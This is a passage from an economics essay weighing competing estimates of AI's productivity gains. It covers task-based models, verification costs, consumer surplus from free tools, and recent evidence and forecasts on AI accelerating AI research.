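Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much other work depends on context and lacks such a measure. Diagnosing an unusual illness, for example, is harder to learn from data than answering a billing question. Allowing for these harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to under 0.55%. The estimated gain in GDP is larger, at 1 to 1.5%, partly because firms also invest more. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent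 in 10 years," Acemoglu says in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, though he finds it disappointing compared with what others promise.

### The same formula, ten times the result

Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize in 2025, and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got an answer nearly ten times as large. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, chose different values for three of the four inputs:

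| Input | Acemoglu's draft | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of that where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

The estimates differ most on exposure, where Aghion and Bunel's figure is poorly supported. Their 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires. That study did not report shares of GDP, and a job can require an ability that AI has even if AI cannot do most of the job's tasks. Their case on profitability is stronger. The 23% is the share that was profitable at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu's calculation in effect holds that share constant for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs continue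 to fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about half within a decade.

The estimated labour saving depends on which trials are averaged. Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain in writing tasks and a 14% gain in customer support. Aghion and Bunel used a later, higher figure for customer support and added a trial in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. Acemoglu had left that trial out because its task was so narrow.

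Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with the lowest values they consider plausible for every input, and 1.24 with the highest. So, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* also stresses, the two papers differ in their inputs, not their method. In both papers, the extra growth eventually ends. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth from automating tasks to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, so their estimate also describes a level effect, though a much larger one.

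Most other estimates fall between the two. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study that also models how industries buy from one another, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work and suggests 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and up to 50% less in other rich countries.

Some of these inputs are now out of date because AI has improved. The main exposure study dates from 2023, and the trials tested models that are now several generations old. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consulting, data-analysis and management tasks in which each year of progress in the best models cut the time a task took by 8%. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity gain of 175% on the affected tasks. The paper multiplies that by 19.9% and 57% to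 get an overall productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

That result is too high because it treats a 175% rise in output per hour as a 175% fall in labour cost. Someone who gets 175% more done per hour needs 64% less time for each task, so the labour cost of the task falls by 64%. With that correction the gain is about 7%. The calculation also assumes that AI is profitable in every exposed task. Restoring Acemoglu's assumption that it is profitable in 23% of them lowers the gain to 1.7%, which is still more than double the original estimate. Better models raise the estimated gain a lot, but the number of tasks that firms find worth handing over to AI matters at least as much.

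In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the decade, with firms profitably automating around 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He argues that automation pays well only when a machine is much cheaper or better than a person, and that the cost of fitting AI into a firm can use up a small advantage. This reasonably supports a low share of profitably automated tasks, but it is weaker support for savings estimated from the AI models of 2022 and 2023.

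AI would have to save half the labour in tasks that make up 35% of GDP to raise annual productivity growth by one percentage point for a decade, which is roughly the size of the acceleration from 1995 to 2004. Savings on that scale would require a far broader change than faster research and drafting.

### A draft that somebody has to check

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey is also sceptical, but puts more weight on the work people have to do after the AI has finished. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that a researcher who switched from the library to Google got the same source faster. A search engine might return irrelevant pages, but it did not make up sources, and a spreadsheet did not make up arithmetic. A language model writes new text, which can be plausible but wrong. Where someone is accountable for the result, that text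 is a draft, and checking it takes time and expertise, known as the verification cost.

Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write a memo. A model produces a draft in 5 minutes and the lawyer checks it in 20, but one draft in four is so bad that the lawyer has to write the memo from scratch, which adds an average of 15 minutes per memo. The average memo now takes 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If a proper check means reading every case the draft cites and takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 65 minutes, 5 more than without the model.

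Some lawyers skip the check. Frey describes how the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court with citations that an AI system had made up. The firm's own review missed them, and opposing lawyers found them. Frey expects such mistakes to get more expensive as AI agents move money and change code without asking.

The argument explains why trials of AI at work have given such different results. Customer support agents, whose answers are standard and easy to judge, got more done with AI, while experienced programmers working on their own complex projects took 19% longer with AI tools than without. Frey also warns that firms that let AI write first drafts may hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and ten years later have nobody with enough experience to check the drafts.

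Acemoglu's warning about hard tasks overlaps with Frey's about verification, since tasks with no clear measure of success are also slow to check. Subtracting Frey's full allowance for checking from Acemoglu's lower figure would therefore count some of the loss twice. A trial that times people until they finish already includes whatever checking they did, but it leaves out any further checking they should have done and the harm from errors that surface later.

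Frey draws the contrast with search too sharply. Anyone can publish a web page, so people who used Google always had to decide which results to trust. They could see who had written each page, though, which a composed answer can hide. Senior lawyers have also always reviewed what junior lawyers write, so the fair comparison is between checking a model's memo and checking a junior's. The model's memo may well need more care, because a senior lawyer learns over time where a particular colleague tends to make mistakes. But the firm saves most of the hours the junior would have spent writing it.

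### Other explanations for the slowdown

The productivity slowdown after 2005 is much weaker evidence about information tools if something else caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reviews many possible causes and concludes that economists still cannot fully explain the slowdown. The financial crisis made firms cut investment and research, which probably prolonged the slowdown but cannot have started it. Mismeasurement is another possible cause, though Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States have a productivity slowdown or a measurement problem?*, found little evidence that it had got worse.

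Weaker competition is a more serious alternative to Gordon's explanation. The most productive firms in many industries kept improving after 2005, but they expanded and hired less in response than similar firms had before, and the gap between them and the rest widened. If the technology had run out of benefits, the leaders would probably have slowed down too. Aghion and Bunel put much of the blame on the largest technology companies, which first raised productivity and then grew so dominant that they discouraged new competitors. On this account, the benefits of digital tools were not exhausted, and better competition policy could have prolonged the gains. This is only partly encouraging for AI, because the same companies already control much of the data and computing power it needs.

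### New products and faster research

The formula estimates how much cheaper each of today's tasks will become. An economist who had applied it to the car in 1900 would have multiplied the cost of horse-drawn transport by the expected saving, and missed the suburbs, supermarkets and holiday trade that grew up because people had cars. Acemoglu accepts the general point and says AI could bring much larger gains if it helped workers offer new services, but he thinks the industry is mostly building other kinds of AI.

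Research is an even larger omission. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's paper is meant to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. It argues that productivity growth could double if AI lets more fields of science advance by using computing power. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their figure, but Aghion now estimates its effect. Chen (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁*, a Chinese news report, quotes him as calling 0.68 percentage points a year a lower bound and adding at least 0.4 for faster production of ideas, for a total of at least 1.08.

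How much research can speed up depends on its slowest steps. Aghion and Bunel give the example of an AI system that proposes millions of new materials, which people still have to make and test. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews economic models of this problem. In some, steps that AI cannot speed up keep the overall gain small, but in another, growth can still become explosive if automation advances fast enough. The model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes innovation. Its results range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth by 2030 to total growth of 15% a year, depending on how much cognitive work AI takes over.

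Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider GDP growth of 4 to 5% a year more reasonable to expect over the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more. That would still be far above anything Gordon or Acemoglu expects. The strongest objection to Acemoglu's low estimate is that it covers a narrower question than the one people usually ask. It may be a fair estimate of the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply and still leave out most of what AI does.

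### Whether checking can get cheaper

Some checking is already automatic. Programmers run tests that show within seconds whether new code breaks old functions, and a simple program that looked up every cited case in a legal database would have caught invented citations like those in the bankruptcy motion. Judging whether an argument is sound or a treatment suits a patient is harder to automate. A second model can review the first one's work, but it may miss the same errors, and a court will still hold the lawyer responsible.

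People can also check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models an AI system that carries out several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. Checking ten steps for five minutes each takes 50 minutes. If one 15-minute check of the result is enough, checking time falls by 70%. This works well when any mistake along the way shows up in the result, as when a faulty program fails to run. It works less well for a financial forecast, where an error in the third step may not be visible at the end.

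Frey himself proposes a slower remedy, in which AI systems record where their claims come from, firms keep audit trails, and the law sets clear standards for how much checking is enough. A federal judge in Texas already requires lawyers to certify that they have verified AI-drafted text by traditional research. If such rules spread and checking takes less work as a result, Frey's argument becomes hard to tell apart from the view that large gains come late. In November 2026 he was still telling people not to expect miracles, according to *Carl Benedikt Frey* (Partridge, 2026).

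### What to expect by the mid-2030s

Acemoglu estimates that AI will make total factor productivity about 0.66% higher in 2034 than it would otherwise have been. That effect is too small to detect in national statistics, where ordinary variation is many times larger. A clear and lasting rise in productivity would therefore count against the estimate, but flat productivity could not confirm it. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a measure adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, which shows total factor productivity growing by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. People who expect late gains would also have predicted such slow growth, so it does not favor Acemoglu's estimate.

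Gordon's version allows for a burst of growth, as in 1996 to 2006, if it fades once offices have adopted the new tools. His bet with Brynjolfsson is a rough test. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. That period includes the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT, so Gordon could lose for reasons unrelated to AI.

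Frey's version is easier to test within firms. Gains should be largest where checking takes little effort, and elsewhere staff should spend a growing share of their time reviewing what AI produces. If law firms and hospitals come to need much less review time for each finished piece of work, without more errors reaching clients and patients, then Frey is wrong about the bottleneck. The late-gains view and this one differ most clearly in their predictions for the 2030s about firms that have already redesigned their work. Productivity growth at these firms will soon drop back to its old rate if Gordon is right, but if AI follows the dynamo's pattern, they will keep finding new uses for it and pull further ahead.

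## The view that the gains are large but fall outside GDP

Acemoglu, Gordon and Frey all ask how much more firms will produce with AI. But people also use AI at home, usually without paying for it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites surveys from late 2024 in which 34% of respondents had used generative AI outside work and 26% of employed respondents had used it at work. Some economists think that most of the benefit of free digital tools goes to users as consumer surplus, as it did with search engines and Wikipedia, and that GDP will leave out much of what people gain from AI.

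### When a family stops buying encyclopedias

Suppose the family that bought an encyclopedia for $200, with a surplus of $300, now reads Wikipedia for free instead and values it at $600. Their surplus doubles, but encyclopedia sales fall by $200. If they spend the $200 on a bicycle, GDP stays the same. If they leave it in the bank, GDP may fall for a while. GDP does not measure the family's gain in either case.

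Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, call the encyclopedia a "transition good", meaning that a free digital product replaces a paid one, so revenue falls while consumer surplus rises. Wikipedia has over 60 times as many articles as Britannica, which stopped printing in 2012. Similarly, music purchases rose from under 1 billion units to over 1.5 billion between 2004 and 2008, while the recording industry's revenue fell by 40%.

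GDP partly includes free services. Byrne and colleagues explain that it includes Wikipedia at cost, about $0.2 billion in 2011, because a nonprofit organisation runs it. Google counts as a business that sells advertising to other firms, so its search results enter GDP only indirectly, through the prices of what those firms sell.

### Paying people to go without

Economists cannot work out the value of a free service from a price, so the 2018 working paper and its published version, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), use choice experiments. Each participant accepts or refuses one offer, such as $50 to give up Facebook for a month, and the amount varies between participants. The share who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the amount at which half accept is the median willingness to accept.

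For Facebook, the researchers used real money. They told participants that they would hold one person in 200 to their answer, and would pay that person only if they stayed off Facebook for the month. On the curve that best fits the 2016 answers, 77% of users would refuse $1 to do this, half would refuse $48, and 28% would refuse $1,000.

For search engines and seven other kinds of service, the questions were hypothetical and covered a whole year. Visitors to news and entertainment sites answered one question to unlock an article, and about 500 people a year responded to each amount. MIT Sloan's *Calculating economic well-being in the Information Age* (2019) reports a total sample of about 80,000 people. The last column of the table comes from a second method.

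| Service | Median to give it up for a year, 2017 | 95% confidence interval | Responses, 2016 and 2017 | Value from ranking losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $13,947–22,080 | 8,074 | $564 |
| Email | $8,414 | $6,886–10,218 | 9,102 | $525 |
| Online maps | $3,648 | $2,687–5,051 | 7,515 | $23 |
| Video streaming | $1,173 | $940–1,490 | 11,092 | $19 |

In the second method, 503 people repeatedly picked the best and worst of three losses, such as going without search engines for a year or earning $1,000 less for a year. The two methods ranked the services in almost the same order, but their values for search differ by a factor of 31, and their values for maps by a factor of more than 150. The second method valued all internet access at $9,694, well below the $17,530 for search alone.

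Some of this difference is normal, because people usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. One reason is that their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand, and few people could spend $17,530 a year on a search engine. Many people need search for their jobs, so the figure probably includes wages they fear losing, which are already part of GDP.

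The total depends heavily on the method. If 220 million American adults who used the internet in 2017 each valued search at $17,530 a year, it would be worth $3.9 trillion, about a fifth of GDP. At $564 each, it would be worth $124 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. The lower total is within the $65 to $150 billion range that Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, estimated for 2011 from the time its users save. The experiments are good evidence that people value search more than the other services, but weak evidence of its dollar value.

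### The same question about chatbots

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a payment set at one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, with quotas to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity.

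| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | about $3.40 | about $11.40 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

For March 2026, multiplying the mean of $124.50 by 115.3 million users and by twelve months gives a total of $172 billion. About $31 billion of the $56 billion increase came from higher valuations, $19 billion from new users, and $5 billion from the combination of the two.

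Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July, so all the growth in those four months came from new users. With samples of about 2,000, a fall this small could easily be due to chance.

The team's estimate for 2024 was $97 billion, or about 0.33% of American GDP according to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). The July 2026 total is a little over half a percent of GDP. By comparison, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned only about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States in 2024, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

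A consumer surplus many times larger than revenue is normal for a new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American firms kept 3.7% of the benefits of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got the rest. GDP left out most of the value of new technology in both fast-growing and slow-growing decades, so a large surplus from AI doesn't show that the statistics have become less accurate.

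### A small group with very high valuations

In March 2026, half of AI users would have given up the tools for a month for about $11.40 or less, but the mean amount required was $124.50. A minority of users who value the tools very highly raise the mean. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and if each of them is counted as $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50.

The total also depends on the highest offer. If that had been $1,000 and the same 12% had refused it, the mean would have been about $184.50 and the total $255 billion a year. Multiplying the median by the number of users gives only $16 billion. Most of the surplus belongs to a small group of people whose valuations the survey cannot measure because its offers were too low.

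The $17,530 figure for search is also not directly comparable with the $11.40 or $124.50 for AI, so it does not show that search is worth far more. The search figure is a median for a year without the service in 2017, while the AI total uses a mean for one month in 2026. Multiplying by twelve does not make them comparable, because people may want much more to give up a service for a year than for twelve separate months. In a Facebook experiment with real money, people wanted $3.92 to stay away for one week but $10.53 for two. Someone who gives up chatbots can also fall back on a search engine, while someone who gave up every search engine in 2017 had nothing similar to use.

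### Whether the answers can be trusted

The AI surveys asked hypothetical questions, so nobody had to give anything up. In the Facebook experiments, people asked for much less money to give up the site for a month when the choice was hypothetical. Their median was $13.80 in 2016, compared with $48 when the choice was real, and $9 compared with $38 in 2017. If AI users answer in the same way, the surplus is larger than the surveys suggest, though results for a social network may not carry over to a chatbot.

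Changes over time are probably more reliable than levels, because the same bias affects each survey. Between 2016 and 2017, the median valuation of Facebook fell by 22% when real money was at stake and by 33% when it wasn't, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

A different problem is that each participant imagines losing a tool that everyone else keeps, which could make the estimated surplus too high. In experiments with college students, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok and Instagram had a positive value on the usual measure, but a negative one after allowing for the harm to people who do not use them. Many students used the apps because their friends did, and would have preferred that nobody had them. Users in the study would pay an average of $24 to get rid of TikTok for everyone and $6 to get rid of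 Instagram, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*.

Some uses of AI work like this. If ten people apply for one job and all of them polish their letters with a chatbot, each would want a lot of money to be the only one without it. But there is still only one job, so the applicants gain little as a group. Looking up how to fix a tap, by contrast, doesn't put the neighbours at a disadvantage. In the March 2026 survey, 84% of users sought information with AI and 54% wrote with it. The correction is therefore probably smaller for AI than for social media, but it could matter a lot for students and job applicants.

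### The output missing since 2004

If free tools create so much unmeasured value, the productivity slowdown after 2004 could be partly a measurement error, an idea economists call the mismeasurement hypothesis. Syverson (2016) tested it in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* by calculating how much value would have to be missing from GDP to explain the slowdown. Economy-wide output per hour grew about 0.32 percentage points a quarter more slowly after 2004 than in the preceding boom, which compounds to 15% over 43 quarters. Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 for every American. Later in 2016, Syverson put the gap at about $3 trillion.

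Only unmeasured value that has appeared since 2004 can help explain the productivity slowdown, because GDP also left out the value Americans got from Google and email during the earlier boom. Free services could account for the whole slowdown only if they gave each person $8,400 more in unmeasured benefits in 2015 than in 2004.

Syverson compared this with published estimates of the internet's value to its users, updated to 2015. Most are based on what households pay for broadband, and all but one fall between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. The much larger exception also includes the value of the time people spend online. For that estimate, Syverson valued 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour, and assumed the internet's surplus was 3% of the combined value of income and leisure. Even with these generous assumptions, the surplus grew by $842 billion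 after 2004, less than a third of the missing output.

The highest values from the later choice experiments challenge this result. Google Maps appeared in 2005. If 220 million people each value online maps at $3,648 a year, the total is about $800 billion, nearly 30% of the gap. At the $23 from the ranking exercise, the total is only $5 billion. If we trust the high valuations, a handful of free services can explain much of the slowdown, but those valuations measure what people demand to give something up, while GDP values goods at what people pay for them.

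Syverson's other tests do not depend on estimates of what digital tools are worth to their users. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries, and the slowdown was no larger where more homes had broadband or where digital industries were larger. It should have been larger in those countries if GDP were missing output from digital tools. For mismeasurement to explain the whole US slowdown, the real output of US digital industries would have had to grow nearly fivefold between 2004 and 2015, but the official increase was 64%.

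Another test compares national income with national output, which should be equal. If firms were paying staff to make things they gave away, measured income would exceed measured output. Income did exceed output, but the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and came from profits, not wages.

Byrne and colleagues looked for errors in the official figures that could explain the slowdown in output per hour. They estimated the business output missing because of the slowdown at $3 trillion, or 24%. They found that the price of computing equipment had fallen faster than the statistics showed, so real output had grown faster. But this error mattered more before 2004, when the United States made more of its own computers. Correcting it, along with errors in software and other investment, made the slowdown slightly worse. Counting free, advertising-funded media as household consumption would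 raise the level of GDP by about 0.5% but add less than 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

David Byrne later found more support for the hypothesis. *Accounting for Innovation in Consumer Digital Services* (Byrne and Corrado, 2021) estimates that innovations in digital services gave each connected user a surplus of nearly $2,000 a year. Counting these innovations in GDP would add 0.6 percentage points to its annual growth in the decade to 2017 and reduce the slowdown after 2007 by 0.3 points. Annual productivity growth had fallen by 1.5 points, from 2.8% to 1.3%, so even if the full 0.3 points applied to productivity growth, that would explain only a fifth of the fall.

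Collis estimates gains of a similar size using GDP-B, a measure that adds the benefits of free and new goods to GDP. By this measure, Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2004 and 2017, and better smartphones added 0.63. These are substantial welfare gains, but most of the productivity slowdown was probably real.

### An hour saved at home

Byrne and colleagues also object to counting these benefits as business productivity. They use an idea from the economist Gary Becker, who treated households as producers. A parent who buys a football and plays with the children combines a purchase with free time to produce an enjoyable afternoon. GDP includes the price of the football but not the value of the afternoon. Google and Facebook similarly help people get more from their free time, which makes people better off without helping any firm produce more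 per hour.

Suppose a chatbot halves the time needed to prepare a tax return. If an accountant uses it, the firm can handle twice as many returns with the same staff, and output per hour rises. If a family uses it for their own return, they save time, but GDP does not change. If the family used to pay an accountant $300 and now does the return themselves, GDP may fall, as it can when people stop buying encyclopedias.

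There is some evidence that AI saves people time at home. Blank and colleagues studied browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers predicted adoption from how much of a household's browsing in 2021 was on sites that did things ChatGPT can now do. Households whose earlier browsing led them to adopt ChatGPT spent more time on online leisure and no less on productive tasks such as job searches and study. Yet they used ChatGPT mainly for productive tasks, which suggests that they got more done in the same time. Using a model of how households divide their time, the researchers estimate that these tasks became 76 to 176% more efficient.

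The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The same estimates imply that leisure browsing more than quadrupled, which seems too large to take literally. The records also leave out phones and measure only time, so the efficiency gain is inferred from the model.

Nearly half of the users in the March 2026 survey also used AI for their jobs, so some of the $172 billion may reflect gains that GDP will eventually include. Governments cannot tax the remaining gains, such as extra free time, to fund pensions, and families cannot use them to pay rent.

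### What would support this view

A large surplus now is compatible with higher productivity later, and Brynjolfsson, who helped develop both GDP-B and the productivity J-curve, expects both. The view that the gains fall outside GDP adds the prediction that people will benefit from AI well before productivity rises, and even if it never does. The value people place on the tools should keep rising as the tools improve, and household tasks should take less time, but official productivity growth might barely change.

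The surplus grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, about 0.2% of GDP. A measure such as GDP-B would therefore have shown roughly 0.2 points more growth that year, three times the annual productivity gain that Acemoglu expects. The two gains are largely separate, so a person could accept both estimates.

That pace will be hard to maintain through new users alone, because 56% of American adults already used generative AI by late 2025. Once nearly everyone does, the surplus can keep growing only if each user values the tools more. If valuations stay flat while models improve over several generations, that would be evidence of a one-off gain at home, much like the one Gordon expects at work. If AI companies start charging for tools that are now free, GDP might rise even though users are no better off, because they would be paying for a benefit they already had.

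## The view that language models do the work themselves, so the precedents mislead

Supporters of a fourth view think the history of reference tools is a poor guide to what AI will do for productivity, because language models can do the work themselves. A language model can write a whole letter, while a search engine can only help someone write one. Most people who argue that the gains are late, small or unmeasured assume that a person does the job with some help from AI, and supporters of the fourth view think this assumption is already out of date.

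### From a source to a finished job

A programmer fixing a fault in a payroll system might spend one hour of an eight-hour day looking things up and seven finding the fault, changing the code and testing it. A search engine that halves the time spent looking things up saves half an hour, or 6% of the day, and even a perfect one could save only one hour. An AI agent can take on all eight hours of work because it can change the code and run the tests itself. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

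If the programmer spends half an hour describing the fault and an hour checking the repair, the job takes 1.5 hours of human time. If one repair in four is useless and the programmer then has to do the job by hand, the average rises to 3.5 hours, still a saving of 56%. Even if Frey is right about verification and a proper check takes three hours, the saving is still 31%, five times what the better search engine offers. Gordon's argument that an office can stop going to the library only once doesn't apply here, because the agent can save time beyond the hour spent looking things up.

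A better model also reaches its users quickly. Factory owners who wanted a motor on every machine often had to put up new buildings, whereas a firm with an AI subscription can get the new model through the same connection as the old one. A shortage of data centres or electricity could limit access to the best systems, but a few large suppliers would have to solve that problem, rather than every customer.

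Unlike encyclopedias, agents can also do some of the complementary investment, such as cleaning up data, connecting old software to new and drafting procedures. In the earlier insurance example, five workers spent two years redesigning how the firm handled claims. If agents helped them finish in six months, the dip in output would last six months and the benefits would start in the first year. Agents cannot so easily decide who is responsible when a claim goes wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect decisions of that kind to determine the pace of change.

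The argument's boldest claim is that AI helps to build better AI. If so, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and the result could be a lasting increase in growth. This claim needs its own evidence, since an agent that saves a programmer half a day may do little for the research behind the next model.

### Results that nobody had written down

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that OpenAI published the proof that month, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No search engine could have returned this proof, because nobody had written it. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in November a research system built on an unreleased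 Anthropic model took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computing from 2008.

These proofs show that a language model is more than a fast catalogue, but they are weak evidence about productivity. Hardly anyone makes a living by selling proofs. A computer can also check a proof in Lean, which almost removes the usual problem of verification, while most office work has no such test.

### Large models as cultural and social technologies

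Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) defend the comparison with earlier information tools in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They argue that people mistake large models for intelligent agents, when the models instead let people use what others have already learned, as writing, print, library catalogues and internet search did. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

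They think a model reorganises information as well as cataloguing it, much as a market turns what millions of buyers and sellers know into a price. A price is useful even though it leaves out almost everything about how a good was made.

Farrell and colleagues write that their view "increases rather than decreases" the potential impact of the models, so it is not an argument for small gains. Their precedents include markets, bureaucracies and Wikipedia, a new cultural technology whose effects they say may be limited. On productivity, they say only that the models will complement some human work and automate some tasks that only people could do before. Because the precedents range from Wikipedia to the market economy, we can't use them to tell whether to expect a gain of 0.5% or 50%.

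Later results have made much of what Farrell and colleagues wrote about models' abilities out of date. In March 2025 they held that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", that making models bigger would not turn them into agents, and that models were no more agents than card catalogues were. An AI agent that writes and runs a program, then tries a different approach when the program fails, is acting on a changing environment, which Farrell and colleagues counted among the abilities that set people and other animals apart. They also expected models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their training data, and a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 35 years is a clear example of such a situation.

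They could reply that OpenAI's models recombined techniques that mathematicians had already published. They did suggest in 2025 that large models might find connections across fields that no single person could see. But mathematicians also build new proofs from published techniques, so this reply no longer shows a limit on what the models can do. Their point that models invent facts has held up better, and lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell have run into that problem.

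Farrell and colleagues' argument about institutions holds whether or not a model can prove theorems. Writers and distributors need each other, but each profits when the other is cheap, and AI companies are now distributors with an unusually wide reach. If people stop publishing because it earns them nothing, future models will have less new material to learn from. Farrell and colleagues also point out that print needed editors, peer review and libel law, and that banks needed deposit insurance. People had to campaign and organise for these safeguards, and revise them when they failed.

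### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development is very recent, and the leading companies disagree. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

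Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of AI benchmarks have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

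The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

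Google had reached a different conclusion about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These findings are compatible, because if writing code takes a quarter of the time in a research project, doing it instantly makes the whole project only a third faster, and checking the new code would use up some of the time saved.

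Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The conflict is probably due in part to different definitions. In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reserve it for the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself, and they write that companies are getting close to that point. An executive also has reasons to emphasize progress, while people writing a safety report may be more comfortable finding that a model has not reached a threshold.

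Hashim and colleagues mention similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. AI is probably now speeding up research at some laboratories. The effect could be anywhere from slight to a doubling, and where it falls in that range matters a great deal for what comes next.

### Forecasts of superhuman researchers in 2027

In the most aggressive reading of METR's result, Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

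The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked out dates in more detail. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's report that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its old rate. Arithmetic gives about the same figure, since progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.

Their main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher". An AI company reaches it when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. All of the forecasters expect this to happen in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are some of the methods they used:

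| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

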